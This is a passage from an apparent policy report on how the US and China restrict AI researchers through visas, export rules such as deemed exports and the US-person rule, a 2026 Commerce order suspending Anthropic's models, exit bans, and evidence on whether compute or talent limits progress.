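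Zwetsloot's main proposal was to exempt people with advanced STEM degrees from the green card limits. American universities produced about 20,000 foreign STEM PhDs and 100,000 master's graduates a year, so the effect would depend greatly on whether Congress included people with master's degrees. Graduates would still need an employer to sponsor them. He preferred this exemption to granting a green card with every degree, which might encourage bad universities to sell degrees as a way into the country.

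In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence instead proposed making it easier for researchers to immigrate. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The report recommended giving a green card to every foreign student who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, doubling the number of employment-based green cards, and creating new visas for entrepreneurs and for experts in emerging technologies.

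Some of the commission's evidence concerned a much wider group than AI researchers. CSBA's *Starved for Talent* repeats the commission's finding that American universities produced 71,000 new computer scientists a year and that the country had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020. These figures support admitting more programmers, but they are weak evidence that a shortage of elite researchers was holding AI back.

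Congress did not adopt the main proposals. A bipartisan bill would have created 100 visas a year, rising to 500, for foreigners working on technologies relevant to defense. The House added it to its annual defense bill for 2021, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. In February 2022 the House voted to exempt many foreign STEM PhDs from the green card limits, but the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August, did not include the exemption.

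### The proclamation of May 2020

On May 29, 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which denies student and exchange visas to certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from a Chinese organization that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's strategy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy.

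The proclamation names no organizations or fields, so Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) had to guess both to estimate its reach in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*. They assumed that it covered every STEM field, because the official lists of relevant technologies were so broad. They also assumed that it covered eleven civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Seven of these universities are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have long-standing ties to China's arms industry.

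The CSET team used the eleven universities' published reports on what their graduates do next to estimate that 2,847 of the 2019 graduates went straight on to further study in the United States. Others would apply after working for a year or two, so the team suggested that the proclamation might block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start STEM graduate programs in America each year.

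CSET called this a low-confidence estimate, with good reason. Four of the universities reported how many graduates went abroad but not how many went to the United States, so the team used the average share from the other seven, 32 percent. Of the 2,847 graduates, 1,353 were estimated this way, including 724 from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics alone. If most of that university's graduates who go abroad go to Britain, for example, the total is too high.

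The share among PhDs was smaller. A federal survey of 2017 doctoral graduates included 5,624 people with a Chinese first degree, and 546 of them, about 10 percent, had earned it at one of the eleven universities. Most of the Chinese PhDs trained at American universities would therefore have passed this test. The test would have affected far more people if officials had added elite universities such as Tsinghua, as some critics of China wanted.

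The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020. The Biden administration kept the policy, and Chinese state media reported more than 500 refusals under it by the summer of 2021, according to Caixin Global's *The Impact of US Ban on Chinese Researchers on International Study Plans* (2021). These figures are well below CSET's estimate, but the pandemic had closed American consulates in China to most students for about a year, so they are a poor guide to how many people the policy would stop in normal times.

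*A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* (Hollingsworth, Xiong and Culver, 2021) describes the case of Dennis Hu, a fourth-year computer science doctoral student at Northeastern University in Boston. He went home to China for the 2020 Lunar New Year, planning to renew his visa, and a year and a half later he still could not return. If the aim is to keep American knowledge out of China, it is strange to shut out a student who already has more than three years of training. The United States made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it deported Qian Xuesen.

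Members of Congress introduced two bills that would have gone much further, but neither became law. The SECURE CAMPUS Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn introduced in May 2020, would have denied citizens of mainland China visas for graduate study in any STEM field. By CSET's figures, it would have stopped about 19,000 new students a year, roughly four to six times as many as the proclamation. A bill that Representative Riley Moore introduced in March 2025 would have ended student visas for Chinese citizens altogether.

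### How "AI Policy Levers" ranked the two uses

Soon after CSET's estimate, the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford published *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of what the American government could do about AI under existing law. It ranked ten measures by how likely the government was to use them explicitly for national security. Federal research funding, restrictions on foreign investment and export controls took the top three places. Visa vetting (refusing or delaying visas on security grounds) came fourth, and expanded visa pathways came fifth.

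| | Visa vetting | Expanded visa pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | Deny a rival insight into AI research; make it harder for a rival to use AI for national security | Strengthen the American AI and chip industries; weaken a rival's |
| Likelihood in 2021 | Already in limited use; further use plausible | Major reforms unlikely; smaller changes depend on the administration |
| Main downside | American companies and universities lose access to talent | A rival has more opportunities for espionage |

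A high rank meant that the government was likely to use a measure, not that the measure would work. The five measures ranked below the visa policies included secrecy orders on patents and a law that would automatically classify AI research, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research. Fischer and colleagues thought such a law very unlikely outside a national security crisis, partly because private companies did most advanced AI research and many legal experts would consider the law unconstitutional.

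Vetting ranked fairly high partly because the government already had a system for it. During the Cold War, the government had separate screening procedures for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese applicants. Since 1998 it has used a program called Visas Mantis to check applicants who might acquire sensitive technology. Consular officers consult a classified list of critical fields, and a leaked version from 2002 included artificial intelligence, pattern recognition and neural networks. An officer who has reasonable grounds to believe an applicant will break export law can refuse the visa. No public record shows how often this happens.

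Fischer and colleagues also found that neither policy reliably achieves its purpose. Vetting makes applications slower and less predictable, which can deter people the government would gladly admit. Expanding green cards could lead some researchers to return home. They cite Matt Sheehan, a China analyst who later followed 100 Chinese researchers for six years. He argued that a Chinese PhD with a green card might feel free to try moving back to China because she could always return to the US, whereas an H-1B gives her a reason to stay for at least a few years.

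This is a useful objection, but the stay rates suggest that the effect was small. Zwetsloot reports that nearly all the Chinese STEM PhDs who were still in America ten years after graduating had become permanent residents or citizens, so they had stayed even though they were free to leave. But that group excludes people who had already left, so this evidence can't completely rule out Sheehan's effect.

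The forecasts have held up well. Vetting has continued under presidents of both parties, while Congress has passed no major expansion of visas for AI researchers. Fischer and colleagues surveyed only domestic measures, so they did not consider an international limit on researchers. Still, all the motives they listed for the two visa policies concern an advantage over a rival.

### Whether keeping researchers out protects technology

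CSET's researchers thought that broad restrictions would do more harm than good, partly because companies can hire the same people abroad, as Google and others had done. Huang and Arnold had only anecdotal evidence that visa rules contributed to this hiring abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, provided better evidence by studying how multinational companies responded to limits on H-1B visas. She estimated that they hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they could not get, and that the most international companies hired about 0.9. The jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China.

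Glennon studied limits on the number of visas for skilled workers in general, so her results may not apply exactly to AI researchers refused on security grounds. But companies have more reason to follow a rare expert abroad than to follow an ordinary programmer. If a company opens its new office in China, the restriction has moved the research to the country the government wanted to protect it from.

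The second objection is that officials cannot tell who will misuse what they learn. Arnold and colleagues quote an intelligence veteran who thought it unlikely that even 1 percent of the 360,000 Chinese students and scholars in America were involved in technology theft. Suppose 3,600 of them, or 1 percent, were involved, and that a very good screening process caught 90 percent of those people while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 3,240 thieves and 17,820 innocent people, so about 85 percent of those flagged would be innocent. The veteran also made a point that is harder to answer, which is that few students arrive intending to steal a technology that probably doesn't exist yet. Even perfect knowledge of their intentions on arrival would not identify those who decide to steal five years later.

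The best argument for vetting is that tacit knowledge, the practical experience that is hard to write down, spreads mainly through people. Controlling who gets trained might therefore work better for tacit knowledge than for other kinds of secrets. Fischer and colleagues give the example of computer chips. Taiwan built its chip industry with the help of engineers who had earned PhDs in the United States, and Chinese companies later hired more than 3,000 engineers from Taiwan.

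The Taiwanese case shows that people can carry enough expertise with them to matter to a whole industry. It also shows how hard this is to stop, because the engineers moved to China from Taiwan and American visa officers had no say over that move. Visas also do nothing about hacking, investments and acquisitions, which Fischer and colleagues say account for most large-scale transfers of data and intellectual property.

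Vetting could be justified even if thieves are rare, since a single spy such as Klaus Fuchs can do great damage. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that vetting might have prevented serious losses without their knowing, because the government keeps many of its security measures and their results secret. But they could see that it had disrupted research. For example, prominent researchers from the Netherlands and Israel had been unable to get visas for major AI and cryptography conferences in the United States.

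CSET proposed looking for particular people and practices instead. Arnold and colleagues recommended relying mainly on investigations, prosecutions and better computer security. Within the visa system, they wanted narrower rules, deadlines for security reviews, and reviewers with scientific training. In 2021 Zwetsloot added that the government should apply Proclamation 10043 to individual risks and make better use of public information. Several American prosecutions had relied on such information, including photographs from the Chinese internet of scientists in military uniform. One expert estimated that China had about 100,000 people analyzing open sources on science and technology, while the American government had perhaps 100.

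This approach seems clearly better for someone with a documented military career. It helps less with a graduate of Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, who has published nothing and might join a defense company in ten years. For people like her, a government has to either apply a crude rule or accept some risk. Checks inside the laboratory are another option, but they fall under export law.

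### From the 2023 order to the $100,000 fee

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made attracting foreign experts an explicit aim. It directed the State Department to speed up visa appointments for people coming to work on AI, and the Department of Homeland Security to clarify the routes for people of extraordinary ability. The order could not raise the limits on H-1Bs or green cards because only Congress can do that. In December 2024 the State Department removed China, India and other countries from a list that required many exchange visitors to go home for two years before they could get a longer-term visa.

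Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. This removed the instruction to recruit but did not automatically undo the regulations that agencies had already issued. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* estimated that a policy covering all 18 technologies on the government's critical list could affect more than 100,000 students from mainland China and Hong Kong. By August, however, Trump was saying he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

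On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, which had previously cost a few thousand dollars. The requirement was to last twelve months unless he extended it. The government later explained that the fee applied mainly to workers outside the United States, and that a foreign student already in the country could usually change to an H-1B without it. An employer could therefore hire the student from Hyderabad without paying the fee if she stayed after her doctorate, but would have to pay it for an equally able researcher trained in Zurich.

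The $100,000 fee is small compared with what a leading AI company would pay the very best researchers. It is a much bigger problem for a startup or a university, and universities had no general exemption. The fee therefore probably favored the largest companies, as CSET had found the older H-1B rules did. In December 2025 the government also replaced the random lottery with one that favors higher-paid jobs. Arnold and colleagues had expected such a preference to help AI employers, who tend to pay well.

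The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities challenged the fee in court, arguing that the president had no power to impose it. Judge Beryl Howell ruled against them in December 2025, finding that Congress had given the president broad authority to restrict the entry of foreigners. The Chamber appealed, and other groups and a coalition of states brought separate cases in California and Massachusetts. Trump had relied on the same authority over entry for Proclamation 10043. A president can therefore restrict researchers' entry very quickly, but a lasting increase in their numbers requires Congress to act.

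### China's recruitment programs and new visa

China has tried to reverse its losses by paying people to come. *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) describes a strategy of improving education at home, recruiting Chinese experts living abroad, and recruiting foreigners. The best-known program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered large bonuses and research funds to scientists who moved to China. Chinese officials stopped publicizing it after American investigators began scrutinizing its members. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000, mostly to experts in fields such as chips.

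The programs have had some success with younger scientists. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the branch of Thousand Talents for early-career researchers. Its recruits were very good but generally not the best of their generation. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. This weakens the case for shutting researchers out, since a scientist refused entry to America may become more productive in the rival country than she would have been in America.

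Recruiting foreigners has been much harder. According to Zwetsloot, many of those who came through Chinese programs left within a few years, and some within months, because of political favoritism, internet censorship, the language or the cost of housing. He considered these problems closely tied to the Communist Party's control of society and doubted that money could solve them.

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners with a background in science or technology. Applicants don't need an employer in the country to sponsor them, as they do for an H-1B. Many commentators treated the visa as a response to the American H-1B fee, which had taken effect less than two weeks earlier, but China had announced the visa in August. At first it was unclear whether holders could take ordinary jobs. Many young Chinese people objected online to more competition for work when youth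 unemployment was nearly 19 percent.

### One border

A country's visas control only who enters its own territory. If the United States refuses a student, she can apply to Canada, Britain or Singapore, or study at Tsinghua. Zwetsloot warned that if the United States acted alone, China would acquire technology elsewhere, since most of the world's advanced research takes place outside America. The most popular alternatives for Chinese students, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, were all American allies, so he suggested coordinating with them on research security.

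Such coordination could close some of these routes, but the allies would have to give up students whose fees support their universities and researchers whom their companies want. An agreement among allies to refuse Chinese students would resemble the export lists of the nuclear supplier states, but it would achieve less, because China's own universities already train more STEM PhDs than those in the United States.

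Visas would be an equally weak way to carry out a treaty limiting AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the number of elite researchers in each country, and the United States met its cap by refusing visas. The people it refused would still be researchers, and many would be Chinese citizens entitled to return home, which could push China over its own cap. The United States also couldn't use visas to control its own citizens, and it couldn't easily remove the thousands of foreign researchers who already had green cards.

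## Laws on what researchers may share, whom they may work for and where they may travel

Visa rules do little to limit what a foreign employee learns after she arrives. Governments use other laws for people already in the country. American export law restricts what a company may show its foreign staff and, since 2022, which Chinese chip factories an American may help. China has relied more on stopping people from leaving.

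### Deemed exports and the research exemption

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the deemed-export rule treats this as an export to her country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, her country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to American citizens or green card holders.

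The export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Without this exemption, the rules would cover much more AI research. The policy goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan. Technology from such research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. Anything already published is also exempt. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore develop a new way of training neural networks, discuss it with her supervisor and present it at NeurIPS without anyone applying for a license.

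The exemption depends on whether the researchers plan to publish, not on how useful the work would be to a rival. If the student takes the same idea to a company that keeps its methods secret, the exemption no longer covers her work there. Even then, the company generally needs a license only if the technology is on a control list or is going to a prohibited user. Before 2022 the lists contained very little about AI methods. One of the few entries, from January 2020, covered certain software for training neural networks to analyze satellite images.

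Suppose a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa works for an American company that trains AI models and designs its own processors. Most of her work may not require an export license, but talking with a colleague over lunch about how the processors are designed might require one.

| What she does | Does the company need a license? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a published paper or downloads published code | No | Published information is exempt |
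| Runs ordinary company software | No | The deemed-export rule covers source code, not the compiled version that a computer runs |
| Reads secret design data for a processor on the control list | Yes | The company is releasing controlled technology to her |
| Listens to a colleague explain the same design | Yes | Technology can be released in speech as well as in documents |
| Tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a chemical weapon | Possibly | The model's answer may itself be controlled technology |
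| Reads the processor data after getting a green card | No | She is no longer a foreign person under the rule |

Testing an unreleased model is the hardest case, because nobody knows in advance what the model will answer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article, argues that some answers could fall under export rules even if the model itself does not. It suggests that AI companies record their staff's prompts to internal models and the models' answers. In other industries, recording who opened which file is usually enough.

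If the engineer needs a license, her employer applies for one that covers only her and sends the government her resume. The company has to keep her away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes see controlled technology without a license, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. The rules for military technology are stricter, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals.

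Refusing a license keeps particular information from a particular person, but it doesn't reduce how much AI research the company can do, since an American colleague could do everything in the table without a license.

Patent secrecy orders apply to both Americans and foreigners. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defense agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects, the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, even if the government did not fund it. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison. Nearly 6,000 orders were in force around 2020. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, but the government lifted it within months, after he and his university protested.

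Secrecy orders work poorly for AI research because the process starts with a patent application, and many AI researchers never apply for a patent. Researchers also often post their papers online as soon as they finish them, and an order can't make a paper secret again after thousands of people have downloaded it.

### The US-person rule of October 2022

Export law mostly controls items, based on who will receive them. The Commerce Department introduced a control on people on October 7, 2022, along with new limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The US-person rule required Americans to get a license before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. "Support" included delivering or servicing equipment that contained no American technology, which American law had therefore not covered.

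The rule applied to factories that made processors at the 16/14-nanometer generation or better, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or better, or NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers. It covered American citizens and green card holders anywhere in the world, companies organized under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. Similar rules had long barred Americans from helping foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs, and the new rule extended this kind of restriction to commercial factories.

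Companies reacted within days. The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

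Press reports describe departures at particular companies but don't provide a reliable total. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. It counts people who might have been affected, and many of them were managers whose work the rule may not have covered. It also leaves out ordinary engineers, green card holders and the staff of foreign suppliers.

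Companies and their employees soon found ways to adapt. Suppliers could send non-American engineers, and Chinese companies could give the work to Chinese staff. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. In 2023 the Commerce Department narrowed the rule by exempting Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, so ASML did not have to assign its engineers by nationality.

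It is hard to say how much the loss of American staff held China back. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer-class processor that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had produced despite the rule. SMIC might have done better with American help, but it had also lost access to some American equipment, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

The US-person rule covered chip engineers but not AI researchers. An American could still train language models for a company in Beijing, and Rehman's later proposal to ban such jobs would have required a new rule. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that Americans might need a license to support the training of AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial work.

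### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos 5 model. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable had safeguards to prevent that use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required a license to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and expressly included deemed exports.

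Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and would have to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not block only foreigners at short notice. An employer has some record of its staff's status because it checks whether they may work in the United States, but it usually has no such record for the hundreds of millions of people who might use a chatbot, some of them through other companies' software.

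Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it.

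Lutnick began to relax the order on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic's foreign employees had therefore been barred from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18.

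The legal basis was doubtful. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees the code or the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to compiled software, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

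An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. BIS continued to claim the power. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such letters, although they review ordinary license applications.

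Lutnick's order locked foreigners out of Mythos. It did not forbid them to work at Anthropic or do AI research, but for someone whose job is to test or improve Mythos, losing access comes close to a ban on doing the job. The order took effect within hours and required no list of elite researchers. It controlled a product that one company kept on its own computers, and it affected foreign researchers because they worked with that product.

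### The debate over vetting foreign staff

The Information reported that, before the June order, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the companies objected. Such a ban could have been very disruptive. The Just Security article cites a CSET finding that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The share who would count as foreign persons must be lower, because many of these researchers have green cards or have become citizens.

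Just Security instead proposes checking employees more closely the more damage they could do. Most foreign employees would get a basic check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would face something closer to a security clearance. Military export rules are a precedent, since in some cases they let companies judge employees by their contacts instead of by nationality alone.

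California law makes such checks harder. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant must tell the applicant what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer access to the report. A company that suspects an applicant of working for a foreign intelligence service will not want to hand over its evidence. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting. If the government ran the sensitive checks, it could keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation.

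Pressure for vetting grew that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September, said he was 90 percent sure that Chinese spies were already working at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he wanted mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners, like those at aerospace companies. His estimate is an insider's opinion, and he offered no evidence that others could check.

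In early October the police arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that he is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. If the allegation is true, he was a serious insider threat, but neither the deemed-export rule nor a ban on foreign persons would have applied to him, because he had a green card. The ban would also have shut out thousands of colleagues who had done nothing wrong. Checks based on conduct might have worked better, though nothing made public suggests that his background would have raised suspicion.

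The Pentagon's experience with universities shows how easily vetting can become a formality. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports an inspector general's finding that two people were responsible for overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon responded by using AI to screen the academics. University representatives objected that such tools had previously drawn false conclusions about research with Chinese partners. Under the rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to lose funding, so someone has to judge each connection. The stakes for individuals can be high. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign in Trump's first term, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges.

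### Passports and travel approval in China

China's measures began informally. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, surprised American competitors with R1, a model that rivaled theirs at apparently much lower cost. By March the press had reported that some of its researchers had handed in their passports. The stated reason, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, was that employees might know commercial or state secrets. It isn't clear whether the company or the government made the decision. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had warned leading AI entrepreneurs against traveling to the United States.

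The best-documented case concerns Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese authorities summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March 2026 and barred them from leaving the country. When asked, China's foreign ministry said it had no information (Caixin Global, *China says it has no information on reported exit ban*, 2026). In April the Chinese government ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal.

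An exit ban works only on someone inside the country, so the Chinese authorities needed Manus's founders to come to Beijing first. Moving the company to Singapore had not protected them. China also didn't need to show that Manus had exported a listed technology. Nye and Sun point out that officials relied on a review of foreign investment and cited no entry on AI agents in China's catalogue of restricted technologies.

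In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Senior academics, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies had faced such limits for years, but staff at private companies mostly had not. Some AI engineers previously had to report their travel plans but were still free to go, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Bloomberg's sources said officials chose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not simply by job title or employer.

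Accounts of the Bloomberg report differ on how the travel restriction works. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes a requirement to get approval, while The Next Web describes researchers surrendering their passports to their employers. Both may be true, since an employer that holds the passports can prevent travel without approval. China has published neither criteria nor the number of people affected.

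If Bloomberg is right, Chinese officials have drawn up a list of the AI researchers who matter most to one country, something Element AI and Tencent could not do convincingly. Officials can ask companies who does the important work instead of guessing from LinkedIn profiles or conference papers. But the list is secret, so a foreign government could not check it, and its purpose is to keep Chinese researchers for China.

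### Whether the September 2026 rules reach AI workers

China's new exit and entry regulation, Order 841, was issued by the State Council (2026) in July and took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other national authorities bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the citizen has violated rules on export control or technology trade and the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. Some news coverage made the regulation sound broader. CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect*, for example, reported that it barred citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security" from leaving.

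Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that the authorities may not use Article 4 to restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer. But they list AI research staff among those who should check, before they travel, whether their knowledge is controlled.

Whether a researcher has broken an export rule depends partly on what she works on. In 2020 China added some AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including speech interfaces and systems that recommend content to users. An engineer who took either technology to a foreign company without a license could clearly be at risk of breaking the rules, but a new method for training language models might not be in the catalogue.

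It also depends on what counts as an export. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's Export Control Law (2020) covers Chinese citizens who provide controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organizations or individuals, much as the American deemed-export rule does. The State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export (2001) cover transfers of trade secrets and technical services, but only through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Taking a job in California does not obviously fit any of these, though explaining a former employer's secret method there might.

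Companies that send technical staff abroad also have to consider Order 837, a Chinese regulation on outbound investment that took effect earlier in 2026. Lan, Wang and Xie (2026) describe it as bringing cross-border flows of business resources under comprehensive control. A company that moved a whole research team to Singapore, as Manus did, would be an obvious target, but it is much less clear whether the order would cover an ordinary overseas posting.

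Under Order 841, a ban on technology grounds has no fixed length, whereas bans for other offenses under Article 4 last from six months to three years. The authorities normally have to give the person written reasons, but they can withhold them if giving them might affect national security. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown, told ETV Bharat in *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these basic protections. China's internet regulator responded to similar concerns by saying that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers.

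Informal controls probably matter more than formal bans for most AI researchers. Article 4 applies only to someone who has committed a violation, while an employer can hold the passport of someone who has done nothing wrong. A researcher under a formal ban may at least receive a written decision that she can challenge.

### The cost in recruitment and collaboration

Keeping a researcher in China by holding her passport prevents a foreign company from hiring her, which may matter a great deal if she has experience that is hard to write down. It does less to protect ideas, because it can protect only those her employer hasn't shared. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so people abroad could learn from both without meeting anyone who worked on it.

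The controls may also discourage the people China most wants to attract. A Chinese graduate in America who is thinking of going home to start a company, as Yang Zhilin did, now has to consider that she may lose the freedom to travel if she succeeds. Students in China have a reason to leave early, before they become important enough for officials to notice. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

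American restrictions could also drive researchers to leave. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to go home, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. He may be too pessimistic, since most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed through years of visa delays and prosecutions. But the government had not yet locked foreign employees out of their own company's models then, and if the June order had lasted months instead of 18 days, it would have tested researchers' willingness to stay much more.

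These laws harm joint research even when nobody changes jobs. A Chinese researcher without a passport can't attend a conference in Vancouver, and the people she would have met there lose the chance to learn from her. The American exemption for fundamental research avoids much of this damage by leaving open science unrestricted, but it is weak as a security measure because rivals can read all the research it covers.

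The drawbacks of travel controls also depend on how many people they cover. The Next Web expects the controls to become harder to enforce as they are extended from a handful of DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers. Officials can watch a short list of people closely, but it will leave out the unknown 25-year-old who has the next important idea. If they lengthen the list to include such people, many more students will have a reason to leave before they are added.

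## Was talent the scarcest input? Surveys and labour data from 2021 on

Governments that restrict AI researchers' visas, jobs or travel assume that developers would struggle to do without those researchers. Before 2021, the evidence for this was mostly high pay and rough head counts. From 2021, labor statistics and a survey of working researchers offered a better test of whether people or compute was the bottleneck.

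### The case for compute

The usual starting point was the OpenAI analysis that Dafoe had cited in 2018. The compute used to train leading AI models had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with improvements in chips. *AI and Compute*, a CSET paper by Lohn and Musser (2022), reports that better algorithms helped much less. By 2018, developers could match AlexNet, the image recognition system that set off the boom in 2012, with one twenty-fifth of the computation.

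A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, while a 25-fold improvement is fewer than five. The comparison is rough because the efficiency figure comes from a single task and OpenAI looked only at the models that used the most compute. Still, it suggests that at the top of the field, buying more chips had contributed more than better ideas had.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave this a mathematical form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell smoothly as compute grew:

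L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. The pattern held over a more than millionfold range of compute, as long as developers also enlarged the model and its training data sensibly. The shape of the network made little difference. A company could therefore predict roughly how much its spending on compute would lower the loss, without relying on a new idea from a brilliant researcher.

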